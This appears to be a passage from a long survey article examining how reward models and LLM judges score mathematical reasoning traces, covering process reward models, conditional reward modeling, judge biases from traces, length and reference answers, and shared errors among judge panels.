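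*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements of chatbot replies to find the common factors behind its marks. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would mean that the factor determined the mark completely. Conciseness and safety hardly depended on it. Criteria that differ enough in kind seem to get separate marks, as with factuality in Pathak and colleagues' study. It is more worrying that the marks for style and correctness depended on the same factor, although stronger models may simply write replies that are better in both respects.

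#### When the overall verdict ignores the marks

A judge's overall verdict also may not follow from the marks it gives on separate dimensions. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures this with schematic adherence, the share of variance in the overall verdicts that the marks explain in a regression. The regression allows for curved relationships and interactions between marks. The paper reports shares from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. At 10%, no weighting of DeepSeek-R1-32B's marks could come close to reproducing its overall verdicts.

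In Romanou and colleagues' study, by contrast, any one of the four marks would explain at least 88% of the variance in the overall mark, since 0.94 squared is 0.88. Marks that explain this much may be copies of one impression, but when they explain almost nothing, it is unclear what the verdict was based on.

### Learned weights and weights that vary

DRM uses the same weights for every question, but criteria can be combined in other ways. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) had language models grade search results on four criteria, then combined the marks with a plain sum, a simple statistical classifier, or a further prompt asking a model for an overall label. With the prompt, using all four criteria was the most reliable choice and did worse than a smaller set in only 2 of 12 experiments. Extra criteria therefore seem to have helped more than they did in DRM's selection tables.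 But the study measured agreement with human relevance labels, and each criterion covered part of what those labels meant, whereas confidence and coherence are not necessarily part of what makes an answer correct.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) varies the judges instead of the weights. It assembles a jury of language models on demand, and the jury's scores agreed with human judgements more closely on average than those of fixed juries in all six combinations of task and criterion. The best single judge changed from one criterion to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary was grounded in its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete. This is only indirect evidence that DRM might also benefit from adapting to the question, because choosing a judge and weighting a dimension are different problems.

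DRM could adapt its weights without any learning if it divided each score by a standard deviation typical of the whole dataset instead of the question's own. Relevance would then count for less whenever the responses hardly differ in it. The three bakers' relevance scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 have a standard deviation of about 0.008. If 0.08 were typical, relevance would have an effective weight of 0.02 on that question, and differences that may be noise would have little influence on the choice. Anyone with DRM's raw scores could test this without generating new responses.

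## How well do reward models trained on correctness do the same job?

None of DRM's three scorers was trained to predict correctness. The coherence scorer, for example, learned which replies people prefer. Developers can instead train a single reward model on responses marked right or wrong. Such models predate DRM and often pick right answers better than a majority vote, but it is less clear what their scores depend on.

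### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for outcome reward models by training a model on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Uesato and colleagues (2022) then compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps. Accuracy was similar, but feedback on steps led to fewer reasoning errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a process reward model on human-labelled steps, and it picked right answers to competition problems more often than an outcome reward model did.

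Outcome and process reward models usually use the same cross-entropy loss, but a process reward model sums it over the steps. The loss is lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels among the cases the model can't tell apart. Suppose 30% of the training responses with a slip like "6 × 4 = 25" still end in the right answer. If the slip is all an outcome reward model can detect, the score that minimises the loss for such a response is 0.3. The model therefore learns to penalise an error by how often similar errors lead to a wrong answer, which may differ from how bad the reasoning is.

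Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use sampled continuations instead, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) does. If a model writes eight continuations after "6 × 4 = 25" and two of them reach the correct answer, 15, the estimated chance of success from that step is 0.25. With only eight continuations, the standard error can be as high as 0.18. The estimate also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a stronger one might notice and correct the mistake.

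*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out a different problem with marking each step as correct or incorrect, which is that it may be unclear whether later steps count as correct when an earlier one is wrong. After "6 × 4 = 25", the step "25 − 9 = 16" is valid arithmetic but wrong for the problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids deciding such cases by labelling the whole trace up to each step, which counts as wrong once it contains an error.

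Some recent methods label reasoning steps without using people or correct answers. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives step labels from the routing in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A step gets a high label if the chosen sub-networks receive most of the routing probability and this share stays steady within the step. Deng, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then had five language models rewrite their responses from the lowest-scoring step onwards. The reward model matched or beat one trained on sampled continuations in all 30 combinations of model and task.

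It led the best alternative by only 1.4 to 1.7 points on average, but even that lead is surprising, because the labels measure a kind of confidence and contain no direct information about correctness. The lead may exist because labels from sampled continuations are very noisy, or because choosing where to restart does not require accurate step scores.

### From step scores to one score

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score estimates the chance of a right answer given everything so far, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying the scores would count an early error many times. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Taking the lowest score makes sense if one bad step is enough to invalidate a trace.

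A product also penalises length. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. The geometric mean, which takes the n-th root of the product of n scores, is 0.95 in both cases. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied both rules to the step scores that Qwen's process reward model gave to 32 responses per question. On MATH500, the two rules chose different responses to 216 of the 500 questions, so a user would see different reasoning depending on the rule. The rules were right almost equally often, with 372 right answers for the product and 369 for the geometric mean. Both choices were right on 149 of the 216 questions, and both were wrong on 54.

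Multiplying step scores can also favour traces with missing steps, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1. Zheng replaced one response in each group with a copy of another, deleted a step from the copy and rescored it. This changed which response was selected more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark, by 9.6 percentage points on average. With Qwen's model, the difference was at most about two points and could be due to chance.

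### Tying each step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the product into the training itself. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that a trace goes wrong at step t if it hadn't gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means that the trace can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that a trace of T steps ends correctly is then

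S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

For h values of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, S(T) is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.60. The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the step rewards add up to log S(T).

If a training response has the right answer, the loss is −log S(T), which pushes every h(t) down. If the answer is wrong, one loss covers the outcome and another covers the position of the first error. The careless baker goes wrong at the second step. If the model estimates h(1) = 0.05 and h(2) = 0.60, S(T) is 0.38, and the outcome loss is −log(1 − 0.38) = 0.48. The probability of a first error at step 2 is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, which adds a loss of −log 0.57 = 0.56. Raising h(2) reduces both losses.

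The lucky baker's response reaches the right answer, 15, so by definition training treats both its steps as error-free. A high CRM score therefore predicts a correct final answer but doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM and several alternatives on the same data. The table gives the percentage of right answers on MATH500 for reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

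| Selection by | 8 responses | 32 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 51.6 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Process reward model | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| CRM | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Perfect selector | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

All three reward models beat the majority vote but fall far short of a perfect selector. Going from 8 to 128 responses raised a perfect selector's accuracy by 16 points and CRM's by less than four. A larger group is more likely to contain a right response, but also more likely to contain a wrong one with a very high score.

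The process reward model beat the outcome reward model in all 20 comparisons, which covered two reward-model sizes, two benchmarks and five group sizes. CRM came first in only 11 of the 20, and its two-point lead over the process reward model at 128 responses is a difference of ten questions. CRM did better in beam search, which extends several partial traces at once and keeps those with the highest scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, it reached 64.1% on MATH500, against 61.1% for the best alternative, but it was slightly behind with Llama-3.1-8B. Beam search may benefit more from scores that mean the same thing at every step, because it has to compare unfinished traces.

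CRM seems to get much of its useful information from labels that locate the first error, not just from the link to the final answer. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues left out the loss for the error's location, accuracy at 128 responses fell to 38.2%, below the majority vote. Using that loss for just 10% of the eligible data brought accuracy back up to 47.6%.

CRM's scores should also be comparable between questions. Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested this by ranking the responses to all questions together and measuring the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if correct responses are near the top. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, CRM scored 0.850 and the process reward model scored 0.845. On MATH500, CRM scored 0.801 and the process reward model 0.781. Like other pooled figures, these may mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

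### Finding the error

A reward model can pick right answers without being able to locate the error in a wrong one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats these as different properties and recommends measuring both. The benchmark ProcessBench measures the second by asking a model to identify the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one.

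Prompted language models vary widely on it. *GPRM* (2026) lists average scores of 87.9 for o1-mini, 61.9 for GPT-4o and 58.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. On the olympiad problems, the Llama model correctly judged 94% of the sound solutions but only 31% of the faulty ones, so its main weakness was approving bad reasoning. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a reward model trained on sampled continuations averaged only 27.7 on ProcessBench. This may be partly because a step containing a mistake that the model usually corrects can get a good label, while ProcessBench counts that step as the first error.

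Developers can also train generative verifiers, which are reward models that write critiques, on correctness. *AgentV-RL* (2026) gives the verifier a reward of 1 when its verdict on a response matches the truth and −1 when it doesn't. A trained verifier based on Llama 3 8B picked a correct response 60.6% of the time when choosing among 128 responses on MATH500, compared with 45.2% for Llama-3.1-8B with only a prompt. A trained verifier based on Qwen3-4B reached 79.0% and, unlike the prompted models, kept improving as the number of responses grew from 32 to 128.

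For code, *Aletheia* (2026) reports that written reasoning contributes more as the verifier gets larger. But the written assessment may not justify the verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that compared two chatbot replies often picked the better one but gave a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers judged critiques by their similarity to human ones, so some "flawed" critiques may have been valid.

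### Do reward models need the question?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, changed the input to four reward models to see what their scores depend on. They removed the question, replaced it with another, or changed its numbers. In other tests they kept the question and cut the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. The models were Skywork's process reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome and a process reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B.

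They first measured how much each change moved the smaller Skywork model's scores, using 32 responses per question. Removing the question had the least effect on both the scores and the ranking of the responses. Swapping the question moved the scores more, and changing its numbers moved them the most of the three, especially on grade-school problems. Among the cuts to the steps, leaving only the final answer moved the scores most.

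The table shows how selection changed, measured by average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the Llama models among 8 from the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B.

| Reward model's input | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and all steps | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
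| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Second half of steps only | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| First half of steps only | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Selection with the smaller Skywork model gained 2.1 points, and about four fifths of that gain remained without the question, as the score fell from 66.5 to 66.1. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4-point gain without the question, slightly more than it lost without the second half of the steps. "Questions matter little" therefore describes the Skywork models better than the Llama model.

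Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a response is consistent, not whether its reasoning solves the question. Removing the question is a weak test of this, because a response usually repeats most of what the question contains. If a response reads "6 boxes of 4 rolls make 24, and selling 9 leaves 15", a reader can check the arithmetic without the question. The reader would miss only a misreading, such as writing 9 when the question said 8 rolls were sold. A strong model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably misreads few questions, so a reward model that checks every step could do almost as well without seeing the question.

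Swapped questions and altered numbers are better tests of whether the scores depend on the question, and both changed the scores considerably. With the wrong question, selecting responses with the Llama models was no better than not selecting. An accurate grader should give the same result, because every response is then wrong. The smaller Skywork model kept about half its gain, so some of its preferences didn't depend on the question. Xu and colleagues also count agreement with the question as consistency, but a response must agree with the question to be correct.

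#### Later tests with other changes

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of these tests on the larger Skywork model and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
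| Unfounded assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Altered numbers again had a much larger effect than a missing question. The paper's text contradicts its table on swapped questions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these models may mainly detect fluent, reasoning-like text. Qwen's scores don't fit this explanation well, because they hardly moved when the wording changed but dropped sharply when the content changed.

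Skywork's scores fit better, since an unfounded assumption lowered them less than a missing question did. But in the published example, the added assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 doesn't change the calculation shown, so a small penalty could be reasonable. The researchers also used Qwen's lowest step score but Skywork's last one, so a single suspicious step can ruin Qwen's overall score, while Skywork's can recover by the last step.

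Planting errors in the steps tests truth more directly. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert a plausible mistake in the middle of correct responses, which made up about half of its 4,687 traces. Scores from Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model trained on sampled continuations, correlated at 0.38 with correctness. The scores were informative but explained only about 15% of the variance in correctness.

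Shihab and colleagues then made changes that should not affect the score. Adding steps that restated earlier ones raised the score of Qwen's model by more than 10% in 48% of traces. If a score is the mean over steps, restatements that score above the mean will raise it. For example, adding two restatements scored 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the mean to 0.7. Reordering steps that didn't depend on one another lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation with correctness by 0.15. These scores clearly reflect more than whether the steps are true, but the results together don't support a general claim that reward models judge consistency instead. How much truth and consistency each matter varies with the model and with how its step scores are combined.

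### Rubric marks against a process reward model

Pathak and colleagues ranked the same nine models on the four mathematics benchmarks by their rubric marks and by Math-Shepherd's scores. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 when Math-Shepherd scored all traces. The correlation was 0.78 when it scored only the most confident tenth of traces and they used its score for the last step.

The rubric marks cover only confident traces in both comparisons, so the correlation of 0.15 compares two scorers on two different sets of traces. The results therefore don't establish that the scorers agree on confident traces but disagree on ordinary ones. The choice of traces alone can change the ranking a lot. With the same judge and rubric, over all six benchmarks, the ranking by all traces had a correlation of only 0.45 with the ranking by confident ones. The sample of nine models is also very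 small. Approximate 95% intervals run from −0.57 to 0.74 for the lower correlation and from 0.24 to 0.95 for the higher one, so they overlap.

The scorers disagree in one case, Phi-4-Reasoning, a model that often repeats itself after solving a problem. It ranked first by Math-Shepherd's scores over all traces and eighth by rubric marks. Each repeated step is valid, so a scorer that looks for wrong steps would not mark it down, while the rubric penalises repetition. A process reward model and a rubric can therefore give the same trace opposite marks even when both work as intended. Calling both results "reasoning quality" hides the difference between reasoning without errors and reasoning that is also concise and useful.

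On confident traces, Math-Shepherd and rubric scores predicted about equally well whether picking by confidence would improve the rubric marks, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 respectively. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the confidence filter matters more than the scorer for this purpose. All these correlations compare averages over many traces, so they don't show whether the two scorers would give the same response the highest score on a given question.

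## What sways a language model asked to grade reasoning?

Reward models may give a response a high score because it is internally consistent, and LLM judges can have the same weakness. The length of a trace, its wording and any reference answer in the prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. Researchers usually measure these effects by changing one thing in the judge's input and counting how often the verdict changes.

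### Judging an answer with and without its trace

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether judges become more accurate when they can read the trace behind an answer. Four models answered questions from two factual and two mathematical datasets. Ten judges then saw either the answer alone or the answer with its trace, but never the reference answer. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without any reasoning of their own. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak.

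The table shows how often five of the judges accepted answers to Natural Questions, a set of single-fact questions. Each cell gives the percentage accepted without the trace, then with it. The published error rates are shares of all answers, so we divided them by the share of answers that were wrong or right to get these percentages.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers | Qwen3-8B's right answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers |
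|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 84 → 96 | 23 → 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 92 | 90 → 97 | 34 → 98 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 89 → 83 | 17 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 91 → 75 | 18 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 91 → 56 | 12 → 63 |

The weak judges accepted more wrong answers when shown Qwen3-8B's traces. For example, one question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. The trace names the wrong person and describes her as a fan with a connection to the band. The rest of the story is consistent with that mistake, so a judge that doesn't know the answer will find little to object to.

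The strong judges mostly became stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often when it could see the trace (84% of the time, up from 76%), but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers. Since 77% of the answers in this sample were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would have scored 77%.

DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled all the judges that read them, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that these traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. The comparison between the two models that wrote traces is less reliable than the comparison between judging with and without a trace, because the questions may differ. The paper reports Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions as 23%, 37% and 45% in different places.

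On mathematics, the effect of showing the trace again depended on the judge. In a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the trace and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer without the trace and six with it.

#### Irrelevant sentences

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as one about the Earth orbiting the Sun every 365 days. When the sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, even though the answers were unchanged and 45% of them were right. When the sentences came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39%.

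Making all four sentences false ("every 100 days") had a less consistent effect. It lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 61% with the true versions to 48%, but raised GPT-4o's from 18% to 23%. The true insertions test relevance, since each sentence is fluent, although Tu and colleagues describe them as a test of fluency. The judges had to assess only the answer, but they were evidently also assessing the trace.

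These effects may be smaller in judges that reason before they give a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that such judges were more robust to every bias it tested, including preferences for longer responses and for majority opinions, but it didn't test whether a long trace could persuade them. Current judges are also much stronger than those in Tu and colleagues' study, but so are the models that write the traces.

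### Does a judge need to know the answer?

Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct probably can't grade the reasoning either, because that also requires checking every intermediate step.

Subtle false steps support this view. In the example from FACT-E, a trace treats the wrong side of a right triangle as the hypotenuse. A judge that misses the error will see a tidy calculation that follows from the first line. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on errors of this kind. The researchers planted errors that should cost a chosen number of marks in correct solutions to the six problems of a 2025 olympiad. On the 48 resulting solutions, two human graders agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with the human grades.

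However, a judge can detect a contradiction without having the right answer, such as when a trace works out that the baker has 25 rolls and then subtracts 9 from 24. Mittal and Arike also found that no judge was best at all three of their tasks, which were deciding whether a step follows, locating a bad step and noticing missing ones. Grading reasoning therefore seems to involve several abilities, some of which may not depend much on having the answer.

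The argument works better for approving a trace than for finding fault with it. If the premises are true and every step is valid, the answer must be right, so a judge that could reliably confirm both could also confirm the answer. But a judge can show that the reasoning is flawed by finding a single contradiction, even if it doesn't know whether the answer is right.

Whether the judge has already read the trace also matters, because a judge that can't assess a bare answer may still be able to follow the reasoning behind it. Few people can tell at a glance whether 347 × 286 is 99,242, but many can check the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and add them up.

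Some judge models solve the problem first and compare the response with their own answer. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the accuracy of their grading depends mainly on their knowledge. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer may penalise a correct response.

### Showing the judge a reference

A reference can compensate for gaps in a judge model's knowledge. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 proofs written by language models from 0 to 7. They then gave six judge models the problem and the proof, either alone or with a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. The table gives the judges' average distance from the experts' grades, in points.

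| Judge | Nothing | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution reduced the error of every judge, though only slightly for DeepSeek-R1. It also made the judges less generous. Without it, they gave 0.9 to 2.6 points too many on average. The marking scheme helped more, and for five of the six judges it worked slightly better alone than with the reference solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes from reference solutions, so they already contained much of the same information.

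Many of these problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so matching answers can't explain all of the improvement. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a likely mechanism, in which the judge finds some errors directly and others because a step contradicts the reference.

#### A correlation that is partly built in

If the problem does have a final answer, a judge can simply compare the response's answer with the reference. Some prompts require this. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the judge to accept only the reference's final answer but allows other ways of reaching it. Judges may also do this unprompted. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of LLM judges, in which the judge ignores errors in the steps and looks only at whether the result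 is correct.

Even a small bonus for a right answer can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose that half the responses are right, that marks for reasoning have a standard deviation of one point, and that these marks are unrelated to correctness. If the judge adds one point whenever the answer matches the reference, the correlation between mark and correctness becomes

0.5/√(1 + 0.25) = 0.45,

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of the bonus. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that better reasoning leads to right answers. The problem affects any study that shows the judge the reference answer, including Pathak and colleagues' comparison of nine models.

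A judge may also go against the reference in its prompt because of its own knowledge, a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines.

#### Hiding or removing the answer

*CALM* (2026) gives its judge the problem and the model's reasoning and answer, but no reference answer. It presents the model's answer as a claim to assess, and instructs the judge not to solve the problem, fill in missing arguments or treat the answer as evidence for the steps. This prevents the judge from finding out from the prompt whether the answer is correct, but a strong judge may still recognise a right answer.

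Removing the answer from the trace itself is harder. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a language model to find the earliest segment that states the correct answer in full. A researcher could cut the trace there, but that would also remove any later checking and might make good reasoning look incomplete. A capable judge could still finish the calculation, for example by working out 15 from "24 − 9 =".

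Researchers apparently haven't compared all three designs on the same traces. Ma and colleagues varied the reference but always left the proof intact. Tu and colleagues supplied no reference and varied the trace. It would also help to test judges with a false reference answer. If sound traces then got lower marks, the size of the drop would show how much the judge relies on matching answers.

### FACT-E: comparing a trace with a damaged version

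In FACT-E, Sun and colleagues try to cancel out a judge's preference for familiar-sounding text, including its own. The judge chooses between a trace's original ending and another with a planted fault, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. Both endings follow the same beginning and are similar in style, so familiarity should favour neither. The planted fault serves as an instrumental variable, an outside change that should affect the verdict only through the property under study.

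The faithfulness score F is the share of comparisons that the original ending wins. Four places to split the trace and two kinds of fault make eight comparisons, so six wins give F = 0.75. Sun and colleagues also ask the judge three times whether the trace leads to the correct answer. A second score, C, is the average of its probabilities for "yes", with a "no" counted as zero. If the judge says yes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and then says no, C is 0.57. The final score is F × C, or about 0.43.

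In the published examples, a correct solution to the triangle problem scores 0.998 and the one with the wrong hypotenuse scores 0. The zero may not reflect the step comparisons, since any trace scores zero if the judge rejects its answer all three times. A more informative example is the score of 0.596 for a trace that correctly evaluates 1 raised to an enormous power but adds an irrelevant remark about powers of zero.

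Sun and colleagues tested selection with four models on three benchmarks. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the full method beat a plain trace by 2.9 percentage points and a majority vote by 0.8. A version that needs less computation, because it splits the trace at only three random places, did slightly better, beating them by 3.2 and 1.2 points. The largest gain for the full method was on ChatGPT's answers to commonsense questions, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points for Qwen3-14B on MATH500, where the model was already right 93% of the time.

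Traces that FACT-E selected also worked as examples in a prompt. Five of them raised ChatGPT's accuracy on commonsense questions from 49.6% to 63.4%, but most gains elsewhere were below three points.

It is less clear that F measures dependence between steps. Sun and colleagues derive it from the difference between two judgements. If the judge cannot tell the endings apart, that difference is zero and the share of wins is about 0.5, so the trace still gets a middling score. A flawed trace can also win every comparison if the rival endings are worse.

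Another problem is that the two endings in the triangle example give different answers, so a judge that can find the right answer can pick the right ending without following the steps. The test would be stricter if the rival ending also reached the right answer, but through a faulty step.

### Length, formatting and confident wording

Showing the trace gave Tu and colleagues' judges much more text to read, so length alone could explain part of the effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured five judges' length preferences on general replies. On a scale where zero is neutral, Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer replies by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter replies (−0.12). All five usually preferred a complete reply to a truncated one, so they didn't simply reward or punish length.

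Formatting swayed judges more than the order of the replies did. Soumik's measure of style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of replies in Markdown over plain prose, while the effect of order was at most 0.04. If judges respond to reasoning traces in a similar way, a trace with headings and bullet points could get a higher mark than the same argument in a paragraph.

Asking a judge to grade the reasoning process may weaken the link between length and score, but doesn't remove it. In *MM-OPERA* (2025), which tests how models associate ideas across images and text, the correlation was 0.38 for ordinary scoring and 0.29 for a judge that scored the process. Some of the correlation is probably legitimate, since a good explanation often needs more words.

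There is less evidence on how certain or hesitant wording affects scores. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a subtle factual mistake may still get a high score if the response phrases it confidently, but this warning doesn't quantify the effect. In Chen and colleagues' editing test, judges largely missed edits that made a claim more certain, which suggests they are insensitive to such wording. Comparing scores for otherwise identical traces, one with "so the answer is 15" and the other with "I think the answer might be 15", would measure the effect directly.

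### When judges share mistakes

Using several judges is a common remedy for individual biases, but it works best if their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, and 20% of the time when they always make the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* gives shared bias and memorised rules of thumb as reasons different models may agree on a wrong answer.

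*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 models from six families for shared errors. Its first measure counts how often two models fail on the same question, subtracts the rate expected from the question's difficulty, and gives easy questions more weight. If two models each have a 10% chance of failing a question that 90% of the other models get right, a joint failure contributes (1 − 0.01) × 0.9 = 0.89. If each has an 80% chance of failing a question that only 20% get right, a joint failure contributes (1 − 0.64) × 0.2 = 0.07. The second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusting for how likely other models are to choose it.

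Three of the models then judged the others' answers. For each pair of judge and model, Kuai and colleagues calculated the share of accepted answers that were right and how far it fell below the judge's overall share. This shortfall had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 with the two measures of shared error. On MATH500, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46, even though the measures came from multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology.

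The link may partly reflect how accurate the judged models are. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 97% of the answers it accepts from a model with 90% accuracy will be right, but only 76% of those from a model with 50% accuracy, even though the judge is equally lenient with both. Comparing the share of each model's wrong answers that the judge accepts would avoid this problem.

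Correcting for shared errors made little difference to the accuracy of a three-judge panel. A majority vote was 84.7% accurate, weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adding penalties for shared errors raised it to 88.2%. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, also recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Doing so might matter more in larger panels with several models from one family.

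A small amount of human labelling can be more useful than extra judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, used five labelled datasets to estimate and correct each judge's bias. Its largest error in estimating a model's overall quality fell to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models. This correction helps compare models, but it doesn't necessarily help grade an individual trace.

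*Google warns LLM judges are biased &amp; unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance of October 2026 recommends checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. The guidance also recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most responses are right. In Tu and colleagues' results on grade-school mathematics, for example, Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right 94.6% of the time when it was given the trace, but 94% of the answers were correct, and it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.22.

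The guidance also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, to limit halo effects, and having at least two different models grade each output. Disagreement between the models can reveal a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

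## Can the scores tell a right answer soundly reached from one reached by error?

A score that perfectly matched correctness would be very useful when nobody knows the answer, but would add nothing when somebody can check the answer directly. A score meant to judge reasoning should sometimes differ from correctness, especially when a right answer was reached through an error.

### The four cases

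The baker's problem, whose answer is 15, can illustrate all four combinations of reasoning and answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 15" | The same response, marked against an answer key that wrongly gives 16 |
| Flawed reasoning | "6 × 4 = 25, and 25 − 9 = 15" | "6 × 4 = 24, and 24 − 9 = 16" |

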